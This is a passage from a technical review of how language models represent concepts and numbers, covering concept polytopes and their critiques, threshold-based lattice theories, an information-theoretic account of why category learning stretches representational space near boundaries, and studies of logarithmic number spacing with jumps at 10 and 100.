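Theorists' explanation of why linear codes arise also concerns the last layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that linear structure follows when a model learns to match log-odds, which are differences between logits. But the odds of "warm" need not rise evenly with temperature, so this explanation doesn't guarantee that equally spaced stimuli have equally spaced representations. It also doesn't cover the middle layers, where probes and steering vectors usually work best. In one 28-layer model described in Lee's survey, they were most effective at layer 15, and nobody has yet explained why.

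### Concepts as polytopes

Park and colleagues study the final step of the model, where each token in the vocabulary has a fixed output vector. They first whiten these vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Then they ask what a perfect vector for a concept such as "animal" would look like. It should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. They prove that such a vector $\ell$ must satisfy

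$$\ell \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g(y)$ is the whitened output vector of token $y$ and $b$ is a positive constant. If "dog" had a larger product than "cat", pushing the model towards "animal" would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The constant $b$ also gives the vector a length, which the earlier definition lacked. But the length belongs to the category as a whole and does not measure how intensely anything is an animal.

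Once concept vectors have lengths as well as directions, they can form shapes. A concept with the values mammal, bird, reptile and fish is represented by a polytope, a solid with the four values' vectors as its corners. Hierarchy should produce right angles between vectors. For example, the difference between "bird" and "mammal" should be perpendicular to "animal", because making a text more about animals shouldn't favour birds over mammals.

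Park's group tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each noun category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out members fell to about 0.

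"Categorical" here means, as in statistics, that the concept takes one of several unordered values. WordNet has no evenly spaced steps from mammal to fish, so the experiment can't test for categorical perception. It also measures output vectors, which are fixed for each token, whereas a continuum experiment measures activations, which change with the text and can move any distance along the "animal" vector. A model could therefore have perfect polytopes and still encode in even steps how strongly a passage is about animals.

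The method would also tend to hide gradation among words, because it finds a direction along which members of a category differ little. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but WordNet lists both simply as birds. To test whether a model represents robins as more typical, a researcher would need to fit a direction without trying to keep differences within the category small.

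### The same shapes from random words

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* presents a serious objection: the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. The critics ran the original code on emotion words and found that words for joy had projections near zero on the "sadness" vector, where they had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. They also found the same right angles and polytopes in five nonsense categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated objects, and in random output vectors from an untrained model.

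High dimensionality explains much of this geometry. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2B has $n = 2{,}048$, so the typical cosine is about 0.02 and the vectors are within a degree or two of perpendicular. A random point also almost never falls inside a polytope with only a few corners, so almost any set of categories will look like separate polytopes.

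Whitening strengthens the effect, as a toy vocabulary shows. Suppose it has made the vectors of six tokens, a to f, exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. Someone declares that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg, a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average $(a+b+c)/3$ and the vector for "lant" is $a$. Then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

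so the invented hierarchy passes the test for a real one. (The critics use the sum of the three vectors, which gives −2. The average fits Park's definition of length and makes their argument work.)

In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe a reply from Park's group that they consider weak. The reply compares real parents with random ones. "Mammal" minus "animal" is nearly perpendicular to "animal", but this fails when a random vector replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues point out that the failure is almost automatic. The random vector $r$ is already nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so the inner product of $r$ with "mammal" minus $r$ is about $-\|r\|^2$, which can't be zero.

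The test on held-out words is more convincing. If the words were selected at random, a vector fitted to 70% of them would not predict the other 30%. The result therefore supports the claim that WordNet categories are linearly readable from the output vectors, but it is not evidence for the right angles.

Nava and Wyart (2026) defend the geometry on different grounds in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close together in WordNet also appear near each other more often in text. From this alone, they derive the order in which the main directions of variation should split a hierarchy. In a tree of organisms, for example, one direction should first separate animals from plants, and weaker ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in Gemma's output vectors. We would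 not expect random vectors to show this pattern, so it is much better evidence of real structure than right angles are. It also suggests that hierarchical geometry needs only the statistics of which words occur together, not a special mechanism for concepts.

All of this concerns single tokens at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to earlier layers and to names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" for a baseball player.

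### Discrete concepts from thresholds

Applying thresholds to a continuous code can also produce discrete concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds a theory of concepts on this idea, in which attributes such as "can fly" and "hunts" are directions, each with a threshold $\tau$. An animal whose vector lies beyond both thresholds, such as an eagle, belongs to the concept "flies and hunts". Adding an attribute narrows a concept and dropping one widens it. The concepts therefore form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a closest shared generalisation and a broadest shared specialisation.

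Real vectors don't separate perfectly, so Xiong makes membership gradual:

$$P(g \text{ has attribute } m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(v_g \cdot \ell_m - \tau_m)}}$$

Here $v_g$ is the vector for the object, $\ell_m$ is the direction for the attribute, and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. This is the bathwater formula with $\alpha$ in place of $k$ and $\tau_m$ in place of $s_0$. Xiong proves that a lattice results whatever confidence level a researcher requires for membership. With $\alpha = 2$, requiring 90% confidence instead of 50% shifts the boundary by 1.1 units along the attribute without moving any vector.

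To test the theory, Xiong used GPT-4o to list attributes for animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition, and to mark which objects have them. He then looked for directions and thresholds in the last layer of three open models. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83% for animals in Gemma-7B and 70–75% for events and cognition across the models, compared with 45–50% for random directions.

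These scores show that a threshold on a line recovers many attributes reasonably well, but not that the model itself applies one. Xiong set each threshold, placing it halfway between the average positions of the objects with and without the attribute. The labels were also all-or-none, so a chicken had to be labeled as either able to fly or unable to. The lattice would still exist if chickens and other poor fliers were spread evenly between penguins and eagles. The theory is therefore compatible with sharp identification without any boundary expansion.

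### What four codes predict

If a code is linear, neighbouring steps on the scale should be equal distances apart. Equal distances don't prove that the code is linear, though, because steps can also be evenly spaced along a curve. For example, if six steps are evenly spaced around half a circle of radius 1, with one at each end, neighbours are 0.62 apart and the two ends are 2 apart. On a straight line with the same spacing between neighbours, the ends would be 3.1 apart.

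A linear probe can make this curve look categorical. Projected onto the diameter between the two ends, the points fall at 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1. The middle step is more than three times as long as the first, and a category boundary could produce the same pattern. Measuring distances between neighboring points in the full activations would show that the steps are equal.

Distances also depend on how the researcher scales the space, which is why Yao and colleagues insist that any claim about distances has to fix a metric. Doubling the axis along the diameter makes the middle neighbours 1.24 apart and those at each end 0.70 apart, so an evenly spaced curve now seems to expand at its centre. This doesn't happen on a straight line, because stretching the space changes all of the line's steps by the same factor. Whitening also rescales axes by different amounts, so a researcher who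 finds boundary expansion along a curve should check that it appears both with and without whitening.

The table below assumes a boundary in the middle of an evenly spaced continuum and a fixed metric. "Discrimination" means telling activations apart without using the labels. The steering predictions also assume that later layers pass every change on evenly. If they don't, steering can produce jumps even when the code is perfectly linear.

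| Code | Identification | Discrimination | Distances | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit gap rises in equal steps; the curve can be shallow or steep | Equal for all equally spaced pairs | Proportional to the number of steps | Equal additions of one vector change the logit gap equally |
| Curved and continuous | Logit gap rises unevenly and may turn back, depending on the readout | Equal for neighbours; wide pairs gain less than on a line | Neighbours equally far apart; distant pairs closer than the steps between them add up to | One fixed vector works over a short range, then leaves the curve |
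| With boundary expansion | Logit gap rises throughout, with a larger step at the boundary if the readout uses the stretched direction | Above chance within categories, best across the boundary | Grow with each step, plus an extra amount across the boundary | Moving from one step to the next takes a larger addition at the boundary |
| Purely categorical | Two flat levels with one jump; the readout sets their heights | At chance within a category, good across the boundary | Zero within a category, one fixed distance across the boundary | Only a full move reaches the other category's activation; smaller additions land where no text on the continuum does |

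## Why learning categories stretches the space near their boundaries

A network that spaces its representations evenly can give answers as sharp as one that stretches the space near category boundaries, so sharp answers alone are no reason to expect stretching. Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and Jean-Pierre Nadal think training is a reason to expect it. They argued in 2008 that neurons that learn to sort stimuli into categories should respond most sensitively near the boundaries. In *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), they extend the argument to deep artificial networks.

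Suppose a nurse takes temperatures to decide which patients have an infection. At 36 or 40 degrees, an error of 0.3 degrees hardly matters, because the diagnosis is almost certain. At 38, where infection is as likely as not, the same error can change her decision. If she has one precise thermometer and one crude one, she should use the precise one for patients near 38.

### From the training loss to the spacing of activations

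Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. A network that gives the right answer 90% loses 0.11, and one that gives it 10% loses 2.3. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal split the average loss into three parts:

$$\text{average loss} = H(Y|S) + \big[I(Y;S) - I(Y;R)\big] + D$$

Here $Y$ is the category, $S$ is the stimulus and $R$ is the activations just before the final readout. $H(Y|S)$ is the uncertainty about the category that remains when the stimulus is known perfectly, which no network can reduce. $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so the bracketed term is the information about the category that the layers before the readout lose. $D$ measures how far the readout's probabilities are from the best ones it could give with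 those activations.

Training therefore pushes the layers before the readout to preserve information about the category. This doesn't yet say anything about spacing, which matters only if the activations are noisy. Suppose that the same stimulus produces slightly different activations each time, that the layer is wide, and that the stimuli vary along one dimension $x$ which contains everything relevant to the category. The lost information is then approximately

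$$\tfrac{1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,F_{\text{cat}}(x) \,/\, F_{\text{code}}(x)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over stimuli, with common ones counting for more. The two quantities in the ratio are both Fisher information, which measures how sensitively something responds to a small change in the stimulus.

$F_{\text{code}}$ is the Fisher information of the code:

$$F_{\text{code}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ln P(r|x)}{\partial x^2}\right]$$

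where $r$ is the noisy activation and the average runs over the noise. For a single unit with average activation $f(x)$ and Gaussian noise of constant standard deviation $\sigma$, this is just $f'(x)^2/\sigma^2$. It also determines d-prime, because an ideal observer can tell $x$ from $x + \delta$ with $d' = \delta\sqrt{F_{\text{code}}(x)}$. If $F_{\text{code}}$ is 100, two temperatures 0.1 degrees apart have a d-prime of 1.

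$F_{\text{cat}}$ is the Fisher information of the category, which depends on how fast the category probabilities change:

$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = \sum_y \frac{P'(y|x)^2}{P(y|x)}$$

The lost information depends on the ratio of $F_{\text{cat}}$ to $F_{\text{code}}$, so an insensitive code loses a lot of information where $F_{\text{cat}}$ is large and little where it is small. The argument also requires some limit on sensitivity, since a layer that could be arbitrarily precise everywhere would gain nothing by favouring the boundary. Under one such limit, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the best code has $F_{\text{code}} = F_{\text{cat}}$. Other limits give other relationships, but $F_{\text{code}}$ still rises with $F_{\text{cat}}$.

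### One boundary worked through

Let the probability of infection $p$ be a sigmoid of temperature with slope $k$. Its rate of change is $p' = k\,p(1-p)$, so

$$F_{\text{cat}} = \frac{p'^2}{p} + \frac{p'^2}{1-p} = \frac{p'^2}{p(1-p)} = k^2\,p(1-p)$$

This peaks at $k^2/4$ on the boundary, where $p$ is one half, and falls towards zero inside each category. With the boundary at 38 degrees and $k = 2$ per degree:

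| Temperature | Chance of infection | $F_{\text{cat}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 38.5 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 39 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 41 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

Doubling $k$ would make the peak four times as high and half as wide.

Now suppose that half the patients are at 38 degrees and half at 40, and that the average of $F_{\text{code}}$ over patients can't exceed 100. A layer where $F_{\text{code}}$ is 100 at both temperatures adds 0.0027 to the loss. The division that minimises the loss is about 158 at 38 degrees and 42 at 40, which adds 0.0020. Relative to the noise, neighbouring temperatures are then about twice as far apart at 38 as at 40. This removes a quarter of the avoidable loss, which was already tiny. When a code is already very precise, expansion reduces the loss very little.

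The peak of $F_{\text{cat}}$ lies exactly on the boundary here because the log-odds of infection rise in a straight line. If infected patients' temperatures followed a wider bell curve than healthy patients' do, the peak would move towards the infected side. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that this shift is usually small, though it can be large when one category varies much more than the other. So expansion slightly to one side of a boundary isn't evidence against the theory.

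### Tests on trained networks

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, looked for the effect in image classifiers. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits, then tested it on 16 images in which a 4 gradually turns into a 9. They made these images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from that code, by moving through the codes from the 4 to the 9. Blending the two images directly would only have laid one digit over the other.

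Before training, the activations for neighbouring images were roughly the same cosine distance apart along the whole continuum. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors. After training, this distance peaked clearly where the network switched from "4" to "9", and the second hidden layer was more categorical than the first. The flat curve before training makes it unlikely that the middle images simply differed more from one another.

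The pattern held on average over 1,650 continua between pairs of digits, in a network with three hidden layers. Space expanded at the boundary in every layer, and more so in deeper layers. For photographs, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a continuum that ran from a dog to a cat, to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first dog, so it included stretches with no change of category. In the last hidden layer, only images on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary were far apart. In the first layers, distances instead followed visible changes and were largest where the animal's tongue stuck out.

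Cosine distance is only a stand-in for $F_{\text{code}}$. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023), in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, computed $F_{\text{code}}$ directly by adding a known amount of noise to the last hidden layer. They used 31 images that change gradually from a 4 to a 9 and averaged the results over 10 trained networks. $F_{\text{code}}$ was highest at the boundary between the two digits, and cosine distance followed nearly the same curve. The 2025 paper found the same pattern between a 1 and a 7, and in a network with four hidden layers.

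A different group found the effect without any noise. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network enlarges a small patch of its input space:

$$\text{magnification} = \sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each hidden unit changes with each input. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, magnification provably depends only on the length of the input vector, so any link to a category boundary must come from training. Small networks trained to separate points on either side of a wavy line developed peaks in magnification near the line. ResNet-34, a much deeper network that classified photographs with 92% accuracy, also magnified areas near its boundaries, and the contrast with other areas grew with depth.

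ResNet-34 expanded the space even around boundaries that it had put in the wrong place, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class. The expansion therefore follows the boundaries that the network has learned.

Zavatone-Veth's group also tested two training methods that, like language model training, use no labels. A network trained with Barlow Twins magnified areas near the boundaries of a linear classifier that the researchers fitted afterwards. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, perhaps because it rescales its vectors in a way that makes ordinary distance the wrong measure. Expansion can therefore arise without labels, but two methods with different results are weak evidence about what a language model will do.

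### When the categories are tokens

The first step of the argument applies directly to language models. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) treats next-token prediction as a classification problem, which the model learns with the same cross-entropy loss. The categories are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them.

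Having so many categories is less of a problem because many tokens can act as one category. Suppose several hundred tokens become likelier as bathwater gets warmer, while the ratios between their probabilities stay fixed. Together they contribute exactly as much to $F_{\text{cat}}$ as a single "warm" category would.

How much the next token depends on the concept matters much more. Suppose only 10% of the next-token probability depends on warmth, shifting from "cold" to "warm" along the same sigmoid, while the other 90% stays the same. Every term that depends on warmth shrinks to a tenth, so the peak of $F_{\text{cat}}$ falls from $k^2/4$ to $k^2/40$. Most concepts have a similarly small effect on the next token. A sentence may be about something dangerous without the next word being "dangerous" or "safe", and the theory then gives little reason to expect the space to stretch at the point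 where people would start to call it dangerous.

The later steps apply less well to language models. These models normally run without noise, which makes $F_{\text{code}}$ infinite for the same reason that d-prime is. The results on magnification suggest that the noise isn't essential, but they come from image classifiers. The theory also assumes that the stimuli vary along few dimensions compared with the width of the layer, which is doubtful for text. When there are two categories, only movement across the boundary affects $F_{\text{cat}}$, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so every direction in activation space could matter to some prediction, and stretching one direction may compete with stretching another.

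The theory also describes a network that has fully minimised its loss. Zucchet's group shows that a context with $m$ equally likely next tokens takes up about $m$ times as much of the final layer's capacity as a context with only one, and that the model learns it more slowly. Contexts in the middle of a continuum are often of this kind, because words from both sides are plausible. A language model may therefore be furthest from minimising its loss in the middle, where the theory predicts expansion.

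There is little direct evidence from language models. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) used Fisher information to measure how strongly small changes to a prompt affect the next-token distribution in GPT-2-small and Qwen3-0.6B. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. For the Qwen model, the distance based on Fisher information had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual change in the distribution, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary distance between the prompts' embeddings. Replacing function words, such as "the" or "to", disrupted the predictions most, although people would not normally choose these words to mark the boundary of a concept.

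This measures the output, though, so it is closer to $F_{\text{cat}}$ than to $F_{\text{code}}$. A classifier's output has to change quickly near its own boundary, so, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out, high Fisher information there is almost guaranteed by definition. Showing that the space expands requires measuring distances between hidden activations.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) traces the same output sensitivity back to the activations of intermediate layers. The paper reports that in GPT-2 Small, steps of equal length in different directions have very unequal effects on the next-token distribution. If a layer's distances perfectly matched the output's sensitivity, the effects would be equal. This doesn't refute the theory, because the paper measures all directions, including many in which no real text would move the activations. But it does mean researchers can't infer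 the spacing of activations from their effect on the output.

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (2026) provides the closest evidence on distances between hidden representations. It tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. According to The Brief, a site that summarises research, the geometry of the intermediate layers reflected what the models predict. Models that represent each token with at most 1,024 numbers progressively lost this organisation in their late layers, while those using 2,048 or more kept it. So prediction shapes the hidden geometry, as the theory requires, but the effect faded with depth in the smaller models, whereas it grew in the image classifiers. The study did not look for stretching at particular boundaries.

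### Where a language model should stretch its space

For a language model, the theory predicts expansion where the next-token distribution changes sharply, which may not be where people place a concept's boundary. For example, after the text "The farmer owns N", the likely next token changes from "cow" to "cows" when the number N goes from 1 to 2, so the activations at the end of the text should be far apart for these two numbers. People might say that a small herd becomes a large one at around 50 cows, but the next-token distribution hardly changes there, so the theory predicts no expansion.

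Chat models that learn to refuse requests should show the same mismatch. Suppose a model helps with the first three of six requests about door locks and refuses the last three. The first token of its response changes between the third and fourth requests, so the theory predicts expansion between those two, even if raters think the requests become dangerous at the second.

The prediction is less exact for activations earlier in the text. Attention lets later tokens draw on the activation at "N", so it helps to predict later tokens as well as the next one. The spacing of such activations should therefore reflect many continuations, weighted by how often they occur in the training text. Cacioli found wider spacing where written numbers gain a digit, which could fit this account but could equally come from how the numbers are written.

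Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same numbers into two texts that call for different next tokens, such as "The farmer owns N" and "Is a herd of N cows small or large? It is". They would compute $F_{\text{cat}}$ from the model's output probabilities at each number before measuring the distances between hidden activations at the last position. If the theory is right, the widest gap should move from between 1 and 2 in the first text to wherever the model switches from "small" to "large" in the second. If the widest gap stays in the same place in both texts, predicting the next token does not explain it.

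## Numbers: a logarithmic scale with jumps where digits are added

Numbers are a good place to look for boundary expansion because the distances between them are known without asking raters. Their boundaries are also easy to locate, since the written number gains a digit at 10 and at 100. In 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, published several studies of how language models represent numbers. In one, he measures the scale on which the models space numbers, and in another, he looks for jumps on that scale.

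### The spacing of numbers

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number N is a quantity". At each layer he averaged a number's activations over the sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of numbers. He compared these distances with three formulas:

$$\text{linear: } d = a + b\,|n_1 - n_2|$$
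$$\text{logarithmic: } d = a + b\,|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$$
$$\text{power: } d = a + b\,|n_1^{\beta} - n_2^{\beta}|$$

On a linear scale, 100 and 200 are ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, but on a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal because both pairs have a ratio of two. The power formula gives scales between these two when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. It is linear when $\beta = 1$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero its distances become proportional to the logarithmic ones, since $n^{\beta} \approx 1 + \beta \ln n$.

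Cacioli tested 16 layers each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on numbers, durations from a second to a year, and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, layer and type of quantity, and its rank correlation with the measured distances ranged from .68 to .96. The paper also gives .68 as the lowest share of variance explained, which is a different measure, so one of the two figures is probably an error. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83–88% of the variance and the linear one 14–32%. The best $\beta$ for numbers was about 0.01.

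One possible reason is that small numbers are much more common in text. Among six million whole numbers from web pages, Cacioli found that frequency fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. A system with limited precision does best to represent common values more precisely, and when frequency falls as $1/n$, the ideal scale is logarithmic. The evidence is only correlational, as he acknowledges, because nobody trained a model on text with a different distribution of numbers.

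A number's digit count rises with its logarithm, so a scale based only on digit count would also look roughly logarithmic over this range. When Cacioli separated the two, the logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variance in distances and digit count for 8–15%, so the scale reflects more than digit count. It may not be exactly logarithmic, though, because ranks can't distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten similarly.

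### Ratios in the models' answers

In people, this kind of spacing is associated with Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the quantity. For example, someone who can just tell 10 dots from 12 should just be able to tell 100 from 120. This constant, called the Weber fraction, is between 0.10 and 0.25 when people compare numbers.

Cacioli asked the models which of two differently written quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the ratio between the quantities was 1.05 and 89% when it was 3. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, behaved like Llama, with an estimate of 0.18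 and an even wider confidence interval.

Llama's Weber fraction is in the human range, but its errors do not seem to follow the human pattern. Someone who needs a 20% difference to be right 75% of the time should be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama's answers clearly depend on the ratio, but its accuracy changes far less than that.

Mistral's result is also hard to interpret. On a control task with ordinary digits, such as 47 against 83, it scored 50% because it kept choosing the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the geometry but no working way to read it out. But both models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons he used for a later intervention, and Mistral scored at least 99.9% in his study of boundaries, so the failure probably depends on the prompt or the scoring.

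For durations and lengths, both models answered at chance even though the spacing was logarithmic. The questions mixed units, so this result doesn't establish that the models had the spacing but couldn't use it to compare sizes. Comparing "1 year" with "200 days" requires converting units as well as judging size, and the models' activations placed equal quantities in different units far apart. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version.

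Cacioli's *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports another difference between language models and animals. In animals, the representation of a number gets noisier in proportion to its size. Cacioli measured the models' noise as the variation between sentences and found the opposite pattern. So even if a model's answers depend on ratios, the reason is probably not the same as in animals.

### Jumps at 10 and 100

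Cacioli's categorical perception study asks whether the logarithmic scale has jumps in it. For the boundary at 10, he used the seventeen whole numbers from 4 to 20, and for the boundary at 100 he used numbers from 70 to 130. He compared two predictions for the distance between a pair:

$$\text{continuous: } d = |\log n_1 - \log n_2|$$
$$\text{with a boundary: } d = |\log n_1 - \log n_2| + 1.0 \cdot c$$

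Here $c$ is 1 if the two numbers are on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise. He used representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances, to compute the rank correlation between each formula's distances and the measured ones. The gain is the correlation for the formula with the boundary term minus the correlation for the formula without it.

The boundary formula did better in all six models, at every middle and late layer he had chosen for the test. The gains ranged from +0.023 to +0.087 at 10 and from +0.162 to +0.476 at 100. He also ran a regression that estimated the size of the boost from the data, and found that crossing the boundary explained 5–27% of the variance beyond what logarithmic distance explained.

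| Model | Gain at 10 | Variance added by boundary | Extra token at 10 | Names the boundary | Gain, invented words in order | Gain, hot/cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | 5.0% | no | no | +0.012 | −0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | +0.032 | 6.7% | no | not testable | +0.004 | −0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | 7.9% | yes | yes, at 11–12 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | 14.5% | yes | no | +0.005 | −0.038 |
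| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | 17.4% | yes | yes, at 10 | +0.004 | −0.027 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | 26.7% | yes | no | +0.007 | −0.039 |

As controls, he placed false boundaries at 15, using numbers from 11 to 19, and at 150, using numbers from 130 to 170. The gain was negative in all six models at 15 and between +0.012 and +0.042 at 150.

The simplest evidence for a jump is that the step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other fifteen steps from 4 to 20. On a purely logarithmic scale, this ratio would be close to 1, because the natural logarithm rises by 0.105 from 9 to 10 and by an average of 0.100 over the other steps. At 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

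### The boost of 1.0

Cacioli reports that the effect at 100 is 3.9 to 12.7 times as large as the effect at 10. This is true of the gains but may not be of the jumps, because the same boost was added to ranges of very different widths.

A boost of 1.0 is larger than the distance between any two numbers on the same side of 10. The greatest such distance, in natural logarithms, is 0.81, between 4 and 9. The boost raises the distance between 9 and 10 from 0.11 to 1.11. The boundary formula therefore predicts that every pair that crosses the boundary is further apart than every pair that doesn't, so 9 is further from 10 than 10 is from 20. It makes the same extreme prediction for numbers between 70 and 130. The other distances in that narrow range are small, so a real jump of a given size can produce the predicted pattern much more easily there.

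Suppose that crossing either boundary really adds 0.2 to the logarithmic distance. For simplicity, take only three numbers on each side:

| Numbers | Correlation, continuous formula | Correlation, boundary formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9, 10, 13, 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| 70, 85, 99, 100, 115, 130 | 0.86 | 0.99 | +0.13 |

The same jump produces a loss in one range and a clear gain in the other, so the larger gains at 100 do not show that the jump is larger there. The example also makes the results at 10 more impressive, because the wide range is the harder test and all six models still passed it.

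The control at 15 holds up well. Its range is narrow, so a jump of 0.2 should have been easy to detect, and the gain was negative everywhere. But its gains can't be compared directly with those at 10, and neither can those at 150. Fitting the size of the boost separately in each range, as in the regression, and reporting it in logarithmic units would put all four positions on one scale. The percentages of variance don't do this, because they too depend on how widely the numbers are spread. (The regression's significance tests are also too optimistic. They treat 136 pairs as independent, although all of the pairs come from seventeen numbers.)

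### A category or a spelling?

Between 9 and 10, the number gains a digit, the final digit returns to 0, and in most of the models the number goes from one token to two. Any of these changes might lengthen the step, even if the model doesn't otherwise treat "numbers from 10 up" as a category.

The token count can't fully explain the effect, because both Llama models show it even though Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also note in *Convergent Evolution*. (Cacioli writes at one point that the token count changes at 100 in every model, but his list of tokens shows one each for 99 and 100 in Llama.) The two Llama models do have the smallest gains and the smallest shares of added variance, so an extra token may enlarge the jump, but two closely related models are weak evidence for that.

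Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found a jump without a change in the number of tokens. They studied GPT-J, an older open model in which every number from 0 to 360 is a single token, and found a sharp break at 100 along the main direction of variation. Their method used no information about where a break might be, so this is good independent support for a jump at 100.

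The remaining possible explanation is spelling. A model that sees "10" as a single token could still learn how people write it, because its training text contains dates, prices and lists in which the digits matter. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues found evidence of this in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025). They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in all six models. They then tried to predict the ratings from logarithmic distance and edit distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one number into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%.

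Edit distance predicts Cacioli's jumps quite well. Most neighbouring numbers, such as 14 and 15, are one edit apart. It takes two edits to get from 9 to 10 and three to get from 99 to 100, so the jump at 100 should be larger than the one at 10. Length may also matter on its own. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models random strings of letters in place of numbers. In Mistral and Pythia, these strings fell roughly in order of length along the main direction of variation, with rank correlations of .89, compared with only .11 in GPT-2 Large.

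Spelling could also explain the small positive gains at 150. Any number below 150 in that range has a different tens digit from any number above it, while many pairs on the same side share one. In the control at 15, where the gain was negative, every number from 11 to 19 has the same tens digit. Cacioli suggests that the gains at 150 spill over from the boundary at 100, but no pair in that control crosses 100. A better control would be 29 and 30, where the tens digit changes and the final digit returns to 0 but the number gains no digit. If that step is as long as the one from 9 to 10, the jump doesn't depend on an added digit.

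Cacioli calls the effect structural and attributes it to the input format. The most direct check would be to write the numbers as words. Going from "nine" to "ten" adds no digit, so the jump should disappear if the extra digit causes it and remain if the models group numbers by size. Cacioli planned to use number words in his study of Weber's law but did not. Another option is base 8, in which 7 is followed by 10. Marjieh's group asked three models about numbers in bases 4 and 8, and edit distance still helped to predict the similarity ratings. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, edit distance mattered more in these bases than in decimal.

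### Naming without expansion, and expansion without naming

Cacioli also asked the models to name the category, for example by choosing between "one digit" and "two digits". Gemma switched sharply at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama's answers changed gradually without ever crossing 50%, and those of Mistral and Phi stayed near 50%. Yet all of these models had a jump in their activations, and Phi's was the largest, even though its answers showed no sign of the category.

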